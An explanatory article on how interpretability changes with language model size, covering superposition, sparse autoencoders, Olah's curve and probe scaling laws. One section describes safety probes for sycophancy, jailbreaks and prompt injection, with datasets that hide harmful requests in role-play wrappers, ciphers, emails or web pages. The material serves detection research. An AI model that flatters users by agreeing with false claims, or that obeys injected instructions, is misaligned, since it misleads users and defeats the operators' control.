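# Whether larger language models are easier or harder to interpret

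## What it means for a model to be easier or harder to interpret

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. This is needed because engineers design a training process, which then fills in billions of numbers, called parameters, whose purpose nobody wrote down. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind what their models can do.

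A "larger" language model usually means one with more parameters. Whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret depends on what "interpret" means. The word covers several activities, including finding out whether a model represents a statement as true and writing down everything the model computes. A researcher can succeed at the first while making no progress on the second.

### Inside a language model

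Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Each layer begins with attention, a set of heads that work in parallel to copy information from one token's vector to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately, using many neurons that each compute a single number from the vector they receive. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token that could come next.

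Attention heads and MLPs both read from a running vector and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Its length, the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, by the paper's count, there are 100 neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 in the later layers.

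A model's weights are the parameters set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular text. The interpretability researchers discussed here study weights and activations. Reading the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer is different, because that text is an output and may not match the computation behind it.

Researchers hope to find features in the activations. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents internally. For example, one feature might be "this text is in French." A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted mix of many numbers in the stream, rather than to any single number. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference,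 so when one feature is active, others that share its dimensions look faintly active too.

### Starting from a concept or from a part

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call work "top-down" when it begins with a concept named in advance. To study honesty, one of their main examples, they design a task that requires honesty and a matching reference task that doesn't, record the model's activations on both, and fit a linear model to them. This gives them a direction they can use to track honesty while the model processes new text. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the same basic method of stimulating the network with contrasting pairs of inputs and looking at the whole population of neurons, without breaking the network into units.

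Bottom-up work starts with the network's parts. Sharkey and colleagues call it reverse engineering and divide it into three steps: decompose the network into simpler components, hypothesize what each one does, and test the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues give a clear example in transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP. They multiplied out each head's weight matrices into two very large tables. One table shows how strongly the head draws on any given earlier token, depending on the current token. The other shows how much that earlier token then raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

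Together, the tables list patterns over three tokens. For example, an earlier "Israel" followed by a "K" raises the score of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". The tables also reveal mistakes. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because two tables of token pairs can't capture a dependence among three tokens. Researchers would be unlikely to predict that error and then look for it, which is much of the appeal of starting from the model's parts.

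### Five quantities

Neither approach yields a single measure of interpretability. Researchers measure at least five different things, and a larger model could score higher on some and lower on others.

Probe error is a top-down measure. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that uses a model's activations to predict a label chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, define probe error as 1 − AUROC on examples outside the training set. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked positive example above a randomly picked negative one, so an error of 0.5 is no better than chance and an error of 0 is perfect ranking. Probe error covers only the concept being probed, so a low error on truth doesn't show what else the model represents.

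The number of features needed to rebuild a model's activations is closer to a measure of how much there is inside. Nobody can count features directly. Researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, and the hope is that each one matches a feature. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommend, an activation x goes through two steps:

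z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. To compare two language models, researchers fix k and a level of reconstruction error, then find how many latents each model's dictionary needs to reach that level.

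Fixing k matters because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the model's width. Even with k fixed, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has structure worth studying. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with one latent at a time and have no such structure. The number of latents is also an imperfect proxy for the number of features.

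Selectivity is a property of individual neurons. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One way to judge is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and see whether they have anything in common. Sharkey and colleagues recount that some early work treated neurons as the natural units of a network, but single neurons turned out to respond to multiple kinds of features. Attention heads were no better as units. A probe can still work when neurons are polysemantic, because it reads a direction across thousands of numbers at once and so can pick out a concept that no neuron represents alone.

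A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one behavior. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes circuits as features together with the weights that connect them. Researchers estimate a circuit's size by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing components and observing what the model then fails to do. The estimate depends on whether they count heads, neurons or latents, and on how much of the behavior the circuit has to preserve. Redundancy complicates this further, because a component may contribute to a behavior and still look dispensable when a researcher removes it alone. Zou and colleagues cite evidence that some networks, including language models, are surprisingly robust to losing entire layers.

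The last quantity is how well a written description predicts a component's activity. A language model, called the explainer, is given passages that activate a neuron or latent and writes a description of what they share. A model then uses the description to predict where the component will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match its actual activity.

Such scores can be high even when the description is bad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" covers all the real cases but also many false ones. It still scored well under an earlier method, which depended mostly on recall (how much of the real activity the description predicts) and too little on precision (how much of the predicted activity is real). They warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries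 grow and features become more specific.

### Numbers, shares and fair comparisons

Even one of these measurements, taken correctly, can support opposite conclusions about scale, partly because the number of features researchers can explain may rise while the share falls. In an invented example, they can explain 5,000 of the 10,000 features in a small model and 100,000 of the 10 million in a large one. That is twenty times as many features, but the share has fallen from half to one percent. The larger number is good news for someone who wants to learn about language from the model, but the smaller share is a problem for someone who needs to be sure it contains nothing dangerous.

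It also matters whether a researcher has one question or wants an account of the whole model. Even in a one-layer transformer, answering one question can be much easier than understanding the whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded table has around 2.5 billion entries. Anyone can look up what the model does with "Israel" and "K". Elhage and colleagues conclude that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in such a model, but that it contains far too much for a person to hold in their head.

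A comparison across sizes also has to specify which behaviors it covers. Suppose a small model and a large model can both continue a list of month names, using circuits of about the same size. The large model is no harder to interpret on that behavior, but it can also debug a program and translate a contract, and the mechanisms for those tasks need explaining as well. Researchers will therefore reach different but equally correct verdicts depending on whether they compare the models on the months alone or on everything each can do.

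### One fact in two models

Suppose a small model and a large one both complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". A researcher wants to use each model's activations to tell whether it distinguishes the true statement from the same sentence ending in "Sydney". She collects many such pairs and trains a probe on each model.

Wu and Wei ran this kind of test with facts from Wikidata. One true statement was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and the false version ended in "United States Marine Corps" instead. They probed the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with up to a million labels per model. Probe error is the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one. With a million labels, it was 0.18 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.056 on the 72-billion-parameter one. The fact about Canberra would probably be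 easier to read in the large model too.

Now she asks for an account of everything else in those activations. At the word "Canberra" the large model may also represent that the city was planned, that it lies inland, that people often guess Sydney, and that the passage is a quiz rather than a travel guide. The small model may have few or none of these features. Gao and colleagues tested models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k held at 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Somebody has to describe and check each extra latent. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a post about the same research, dictionaries may have to be huge to nearly cover the concepts in a frontier model.

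The capital can therefore be easier to read from the large model even though the model as a whole is harder to account for, because one direction has become clearer while the number of directions has gone up. The example assumes that both trends would appear in the same pair of models, but the two results come from different model families.

### Olah's curve

A well-known graph of how interpretability changes with scale is older than most of these measurements on language models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, publicized it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he posted on 1 November 2019. According to the post, Olah liked to use this graph, which plots a model's interpretability against its strength.

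The line starts high, with models as simple as linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to read, and then drops. Olah's theory was that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that don't quite match. Stronger models have that capacity, so the line climbs again as their concepts become crisp, and it peaks at around human-level performance. The evidence for this climb came from image classifiers. Past the peak, the line falls again as the concepts stay crisp but become alien. In the comments under the post, Olah said he expected these models to use abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalize them but take more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that this last decline only reflects the limits of a human reader, and that a reader with suitable assistance might see no decline.

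Olah was optimistic about whole models as well as single concepts. He thought that people could eventually translate a network into something like computer code, faithful to the original and understandable by humans, though it might be as long as the entire Linux kernel and so take an enormous amount of reading. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to find human concepts in the wiring of a brain, even though humans understand those concepts easily. On this objection, the curve does not distinguish how clear a model's concepts are from how hard they are to find.

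In an exchange in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the one-layer transformer work, doubted that the dip exists for language models. He argued that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images", where tiny models are really hard to interpret. Another researcher replied that the curve starts high, so easily interpreted one-layer models fit it well enough, and that today's large models may not have crossed the valley yet. Nanda answered that the diagram was just different for language.

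The reply has some merit. Results from tiny models can't show what happens on the far side of the valley, and a curve that allows for both easy small models and hard large ones is hard to disprove. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues decoded also lacked MLP layers, the part of the transformer they had much less success interpreting. Still, Nanda's point removes the main reason to apply the curve to language models, because the image models that inspired it behaved differently from language models at small sizes. A commenter proposed keeping the curve but changing its vertical axis to the total capability that people can explain. People may almost fully understand a tiny transformer that does very little, so the total they can explain could rise with model size even as the share falls.

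In response, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition that he wasn't confident in. He still saw a trend in some image models, though he called his observations neither rigorous nor systematic, and he listed several possible explanations besides confused concepts. Overfitting might make features harder to read. Later models might have less superposition. Overfitting might also cause superposition, since a feature that detects one very specific case is rarely active and so can share dimensions with little interference. Or the pattern might be specific to vision models. He suspected a mix of quite a few of these.

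Olah thought superposition was "really the driving force" for language models. Language features are typically much sparser than vision features, meaning each is absent more of the time, and two features that are seldom active together can overlap with little interference. He also noted that larger models, which have more neurons, may in some cases store fewer features in superposition. If so, individual neurons could become easier to interpret as a model grows, even while the total number of features keeps rising.

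## How well named concepts can be read from larger models

Researchers have measured how probe error changes with model size closely enough to fit formulas to it. The error falls as models grow for nearly every concept they have tried, though the rate differs a lot between concepts and between model families. In an early example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes for place and time on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. Wu and Wei report that these probes read both quantities better in the larger models. Three sizes of one family can show that error falls with size, but they give little information about how fast. To measure the rate, Wu and Wei varied model size, model family, concept, number of labels and type of probe together.

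### Training and scoring a probe

The simpler of their two probes reads one layer at one token. To train it on truth, a researcher first collects statements with known labels, 1 for false and 0 for true. She passes each statement to the language model as a user's message and records the residual stream at the last token before the model would begin its reply. In Qwen2.5-7B this vector, x, has 3,584 numbers. The probe then computes

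p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a single offset, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p comes out near 1 for false statements and near 0 for true ones, while the language model's weights stay fixed. This is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which helps keep the probe from memorizing its examples when labels are few. Nobody knows beforehand which layer will work best or how strong the penalty should be, so Wu and Wei try eight penalty strengths and, in most models, five layers, and pick one combination for each training run.

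Suppose a probe gives three new false statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two new true ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false statement with a true one, and the false one scores higher in five of them. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and the probe error is the remaining 0.17. Only the ranking counts, so no cutoff score for flagging statements is needed. Each test set has 36,000 examples, and each reported error is the average of three runs with different random draws of training data.

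Their second probe, CC++, comes from earlier work on defending models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It reads all the layers at every token, smooths the scores over neighboring tokens, and uses the highest smoothed score for the whole text. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 100,352 weights, almost thirty times as many as the last-token probe. The results below are from CC++ unless otherwise noted.

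### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Existing safety datasets were too easy for this purpose. Wu and Wei tried 26, and on 14 they could also run a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs a text contains. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. A probe that does well on such data may be detecting little more than vocabulary, and if it does well after 32 examples, there is hardly any improvement left to measure.

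They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the few words that decide the label. Each dataset has up to a million labels. The truth dataset swaps the last part of a factual statement, as in the example of Bruce Darnell's military service. It covers 37 relations, and those in the test set, such as who is married to whom, never appear in training. This means a truth probe can't succeed by learning which answers to one kind of question tend to be false.

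The sycophancy dataset turns these facts into conversations. A user insists on a claim, the assistant agrees in the same words each time, and the label depends on whether the claim was false. Wu and Wei kept only facts that the instruction-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged correctly, so that agreement with a false claim would be less likely to come from ignorance. In the policy dataset, each piece of content appears twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't.

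The last three datasets concern harmful requests. In one pair, somebody asks which home printer produces convincing fake twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless version they ask about stage money. The general-harm dataset presents these requests without any surrounding text. The jailbreak dataset puts them inside 261 wrappers, such as role-play instructions or simple ciphers, and the prompt-injection dataset hides them in material that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page. Both requests in a pair get the same wrapper, so the probe has to detect harm from the request itself.

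Wu and Wei ran both probes on 20 models. Seven are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other 13 come from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3. All 20 are base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to behave as assistants.

### How error falls with size

The drop in truth error across the seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.18 to 0.056 with a million labels, is a regular one. Plotted with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the seven points lie close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law:

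E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error the formula gives for a one-billion-parameter model, and α sets how quickly the error shrinks as N grows. For truth on Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, and no model lies more than 0.012 from the line. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. The error therefore falls steadily but slowly, and halving it takes a model roughly 24 times as large.

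Wu and Wei also fitted two other formulas, each including a minimum error that larger models and more labels could not remove. On five of the six tasks, the fitted minimum was zero under both formulas, and the highest value on any task was 0.002. Within the range they measured, the results show no sign that the improvement is about to stop.

A power law that fits seven points well might still predict an eighth poorly, so they fitted the law to a family's smaller models and predicted the next one. Across tasks, families and probes, the prediction came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent of cases. It came within 25 percent of the true error in 72 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for assuming that the next model would do no better than the last. In a harder test, they used only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, to predict the error of the 72-billion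 one. The law came within 0.02 in 73 percent of the combinations of task and probe, compared with 18 percent for assuming no change.

### Larger models need fewer labels

Few people who build a probe have a million labels. E(N) is only the floor, the error that a probe approaches when labels are plentiful, and with no labels at all the error is 0.5. A second law describes the path between them, where D is the number of labels:

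E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The part in parentheses is the full distance from chance to the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that distance that remains. The fraction is 1 when D is zero, is one half when D√N equals B, and approaches zero as the number of labels grows. For truth on Qwen2.5, B is 3,400.

For a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or 0.098. The share still to go is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × √7), or 0.114. Multiplying that share by the distance of 0.402 gives 0.046, so the predicted error is about 0.14. For a 72-billion-parameter model with the same labels, the floor is 0.059 and the share still to go is 0.039, which gives a predicted error of about 0.076. The larger model's predicted error is lower because its floor is lower and the same labels bring it closer to that floor.

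The formula somewhat underestimates the 7-billion model's error. That model needs 6,200 labels to reach a measured error of 0.20 and 16,000 to reach 0.15, so its actual error at 10,000 labels is between 0.15 and 0.20. Across all seven sizes and ten label counts, the formula is typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115, because it describes 70 measurements with only three constants.

The saving in labels is clearest when each model is fitted with its own curve. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, while the 72-billion-parameter model needs about 240. The number doesn't fall steadily with size, since the 7-billion model needs more than twice as many labels as the 3-billion one. The √N in the formula smooths out this irregularity. It implies that one label on the largest model closes as much of the distance as about 12 on the smallest, while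 the separate curves suggest a ratio closer to 34.

CC++ needs fewer examples on larger Qwen2.5 models, which is a little surprising because a probe with more weights would normally need more. Larger models have longer activation vectors and more layers, so CC++ grows from 21,504 weights on the smallest model to 655,360 on the largest. The drop in examples suggests that the difference between true and false statements stands out more strongly in the activations of the larger models.

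The last-token probe follows the same size law. Its error falls more gradually as labels are added, which Wu and Wei describe by adding a constant to the label law. With few labels, the probe beats CC++ at every model size. With a million labels CC++ is ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.08 AUROC on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to less than 0.005 on the two largest. So a single vector from a large model holds nearly everything about truth that CC++ can find, while a good reading from the small model requires many layers and tokens.

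The choice of layer also matters less in larger models. The best single layer is between 64 and 80 percent of the way through each Qwen2.5 model. With 100,000 labels, reading that layer instead of the last one lowers the error by 0.084 at 0.5 billion parameters but by only 0.018 at 72 billion. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on average across 13 models, so the linear probe doesn't seem to miss much at the layer it reads.

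The laws can help researchers decide whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei estimated the computing needed to process the examples as parameters times labels, and looked at 45 cases in which one option clearly needed less. The laws, fitted beforehand on smaller models, correctly predicted which option that was in 33 cases. This measure leaves out the work of labeling, so if people have to write each label by hand, the larger model will often be the better choice.

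### Differences between concepts and families

Every concept follows the size law on Qwen2.5, but each at a different rate. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error floor, and the number of labels Wu and Wei needed to reduce the error to 0.10.

| Concept | Factor per doubling | Labels at 0.5B | Labels at 7B | Labels at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
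| Sycophancy | 0.75 | not reached | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.86 | not reached | not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | not reached | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | not reached | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | not reached | 220,000 | 88,000 |

"Not reached" means that a million labels weren't enough. General harm and jailbreak use largely the same requests, but at 72 billion parameters the jailbreak wrapper raises the number of labels needed from 120 to 20,000. A concept that is easy to read in plain text can therefore be much harder to read in the text an attacker would write. Policy violation improves slowly, and its points scatter most around the line. Wu and Wei suspect that its labels, which mix human votes with language models' judgments, are noisier than the rest. If so, some of the remaining error comes from the labels, and a larger model can't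 remove it.

The families differ at least as much. For truth, each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Over a tenfold increase in size, Qwen3.5's rate would cut the error by about 60 percent and Ministral-3's by about 20 percent. Some of this spread may be noise, because OLMo-3 has only two sizes and Ministral-3 three. When Wu and Wei fit the law to pairs of neighboring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so one pair would suggest that truth gets slightly harder to read as models grow. The estimate becomes stable only when the largest model is about ten times the size of the smallest. The slow rates of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 fall within the range that such short runs of model sizes produce, but the fast rates of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are above it.

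Even so, the error of both probes fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family. CC++ improves least on policy violation with Gemma-4, where doubling the model's size removes only about 3 percent of the error.

Truth error also falls for reasons other than parameter count. By the fitted line, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has an error of about 0.055, which matches the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from an earlier generation. Error also fell during the training of OLMo-3 7B, while its parameter count stayed fixed. The last-token probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released model. Size looks like one of several ways to get a better model, and truth seems to become easier to read with each of them. However, a better model may also have learned more facts, which is one of several reasons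 to be careful about calling it more readable.

### Where the measurements stop

The main results cover base models, but the models people use have had further training. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe for truth on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the error at each size was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's, and it fell with size at a similar rate. Two later post-trained models, from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, had errors slightly above the line for base models. Nobody has yet fitted the laws to post-trained models on the other five tasks.

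The 20 models are also dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious whether N should be the total or the active number. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, had an error of 0.044. The family's line gives 0.028 for a dense model of the full size and 0.089 for one of the active size. The error of a Gemma-4 mixture also fell between its two predictions, and both mixtures' errors were closer to the prediction for the full size.

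The largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters. Extending the Qwen2.5 trend line to a trillion would give a truth error of about 0.033. The successful prediction from 3 to 72 billion somewhat supports this estimate, because that jump was proportionally larger. But a prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.02, and a miss of that size would be more than half of the error predicted at a trillion.

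Finally, the test data resemble the training data. Truth and sycophancy probes are tested on new relations, but the statements come from the same source and use the same kind of template. Jailbreak and prompt injection probes are tested on new requests, but the wrappers come from the collections used in training, and a real attacker can write one that isn't in any of them. The laws describe how well a probe reads a concept in text similar to its training data. They don't show that its performance on unfamiliar text improves with model size at the same rate.

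### Grammar

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied grammar using an even simpler probe and much smaller models, 25 in all, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They computed a direction by taking the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activation, after centering, points along this direction rather than against it.

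The probe was fitted on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested on 67 other datasets, each built around one kind of contrast, such as "these dogs like" against "these dogs likes". A probe succeeded on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4 percent) in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 63 (94.0 percent) in Qwen3-14B.

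That threshold is low, so the second figure doesn't mean that the probe classifies 94 percent of sentences correctly. In the five models with the strongest signal, English accuracy averaged about two thirds. Li and Kim wanted to see how much such a simple method could recover, and they always read the last layer rather than searching for the best one. This may have made the small models look worse than they are, because the choice of layer affects small models a lot in the Qwen2.5 results.

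In a second experiment, they fitted a probe on one kind of contrast and tested it on the others. Model size explained 59.0 percent of the variation between models in how well the probe worked when it read the end of the sentence, and 51.5 percent when it read the word where the grammar goes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had the best result at the end of the sentence, ahead of several larger models.

The usual test of a model's grammar is whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. Li and Kim also tested whether the probe rated the correct sentence as more grammatical. In small models the probabilities worked much better, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap narrowed as models grew, and in some of the larger ones the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points. For this concept, then, a large model's activations can be more informative than its probabilities.

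To test whether the probe merely detects unlikely sentences, Li and Kim fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should lower the accuracy of a probe that relies on probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points, and only the smallest models lost a noticeable share of their successes.

### Problem difficulty

Other concepts gain much less from scale. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The difficulty labels were based on how well people had done for contest mathematics and competitive programming, and on how often other language models had succeeded for a set of school-level word problems. They scored the probes by rank correlation, where 1 means that the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order.

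The correlation improves with model size at different rates for the two kinds of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between the correlation and 1. Each doubling of model size shrinks that gap by about 4.5 percent for programming and 3 percent for contest mathematics, but by only 1.4 percent for the difficulty scores derived from models. All three rates are much lower than the 14 percent for truth on Qwen2.5, although that figure measures probe error rather than a gap in rank correlation. The fits are also loose, with size accounting for 40 percent of the variation in contest mathematics and 12 percent in the school problems.

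Mixing many families hides some of the pattern. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models show it more clearly:

| Model size | Contest math, rated from people | Programming, rated from people | School math, rated from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| 3B | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| 70B | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |

All three columns rise at every step. But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models' scores on the school problems barely change, going from 0.526 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.527 at 72 billion, with a dip in between. The overall trend is therefore weak both because model families differ and because scores rise slowly.

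Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty as people experience it better than difficulty as models experience it. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the two kinds of difficulty label cover different problems. Contest questions may vary more in difficulty than school exercises, which would make them easier to rank with either kind of label. A fair test would use both kinds of label on the same problems. It would also correct for the fact that each model's score comes from its best layer and token position, since a larger model has more layers to choose from.

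### Facts from the prompt

The power laws so far describe gradual change, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found something closer to a step. The researchers tested whether a model keeps track of information it has just read. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks which task belongs to one of the names. The researchers use a probe at a middle layer to try to read the right answer from the activations at the end of the question. The pairings are random each time, so world knowledge doesn't help.

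The comparison uses Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The prompt lists six pairings, so picking one of its tasks at random succeeds 17 percent of the time. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy was at or barely above that level in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 65 and 71 percent in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Accuracy rises sharply between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but barely changes with a further sevenfold increase. For truth, the Qwen2.5 law would predict that the same sevenfold increase cuts the error by about a third.

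A plausible explanation is that small models fail to keep the pairings apart, so a probe has nothing to detect, while a model that does keep them apart gains little from further size because the task is so simple. Five models are too few to confirm this. Results from a second family, OLMo-2, don't settle the matter, because Ravulapalli and Chadha lack the code that produced the probe results, so nobody can check how those results were obtained.

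The model also didn't always give the right answer when a probe could read it. In a separate set of 400 trials, the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 272 incorrectly, and a probe identified the right task in 225 of those. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that the model loses the information on its way to an answer, because the scores it gives the candidate answers may still contain information about the right task even when another candidate scores highest. They trained one decoder on those scores and another on the final activations, and found no clear advantage for the activations when the fully trained model answered incorrectly.

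## Why better probe accuracy may not mean a more readable model

A probe may make fewer errors on a larger model because the model contains more information, because its extra dimensions let the probe fit labels by accident, or because the probe picks up information the model never uses. Of the explanations below, only reduced interference would make the same knowledge easier to read. For facts, greater knowledge could account for the whole improvement, and testing on new examples nearly rules out accidental fitting.

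### The larger model may know more

A probe can't recover a fact the model never learned, and the truth dataset contains many obscure facts. Wu and Wei sampled its subjects across all levels of fame so that well-known people and places wouldn't dominate.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows a share q of the facts. The probe reads every known fact perfectly and gives a middling score to any statement about an unknown one. It then ranks a false statement above a true one whenever the model knows at least one of the two facts, and guesses when it knows neither:

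probe error = (1 − q)² / 2

The measured probe error was 0.18 on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the 72-billion-parameter one. Those errors would correspond to the smaller model having learned 40 percent of the facts and the larger one 67 percent. Nobody measured these shares, but they are plausible, and they would account for the entire improvement without any learned fact becoming easier to read.

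The sycophancy dataset offers a partial check because it includes only facts that the smallest instruction-tuned model judged correctly. If that model already knows these facts, learning more shouldn't help, yet probe error falls by about 25 percent with each doubling of model size, compared with 14 percent for the truth dataset. But the filter is weak. A pair of statements passed if the model answered "yes" to the true one and "no" to the false one. About one in eight of the truth dataset's pairs passed (71,708), while a model that flipped a coin for each answer would pass one in four. The model may therefore have guessed many of these facts correctly. A stronger test would ask each model about every fact in several wordings and probe only the facts it always gets right.

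Another approach is to compare probes with the models' own answers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, gave four models descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and tested whether they could identify the class, in this case France. For the models' own answers, they took the class name to which the model gave the highest probability. They also trained a probe using only the class names, applied it to the output of each attention head, and reported the best head. These are the averages over their eight tasks, where guessing would score between 17 and 25 percent:

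| Model | Own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 76% |

The probe's lead over the model's answers shrinks from 14 points to 2 as models get larger. If scale mainly made existing knowledge easier to read, that lead should grow. But a small model's answers may understate what it knows. When GPT-2 Small had to identify languages, its answers were right 16 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe reached 83 percent. So answers improve with size partly because larger models are better at expressing knowledge that small models already have. On grammar, by contrast, Li and Kim's probes gained on the models' own probabilities as size increased, so the effect of size on the comparison seems to depend on the concept.

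Nonlinear probes can help test whether small models hold the information in a tangled form that a linear probe can't read. If they did, a small neural network probe should beat the linear probe on small models and lose its advantage on large ones. But the small networks that Wu and Wei tried did no better than the linear probe on average, and with a million labels the gap between the two kinds of probe varied by only about 0.01 AUROC across models. So the missing information was probably not at that layer and token in any form these networks could use. CC++'s lead on the smallest model shows that some of it was elsewhere in the model.

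### A wider model may have less interference

Interference is the explanation most favorable to the idea that larger models are more readable. To see how it depends on width, take two random directions u and v of length 1 in d dimensions. Rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one. The overlap u·v is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, which shrinks as the width d grows.

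Now suppose a probe reads a concept along u while k other features are active at strength 1, each in its own random direction. Each one adds a positive or negative error of about 1/√d. Independent errors add up through their squares, so the total is

noise ≈ √(k/d)

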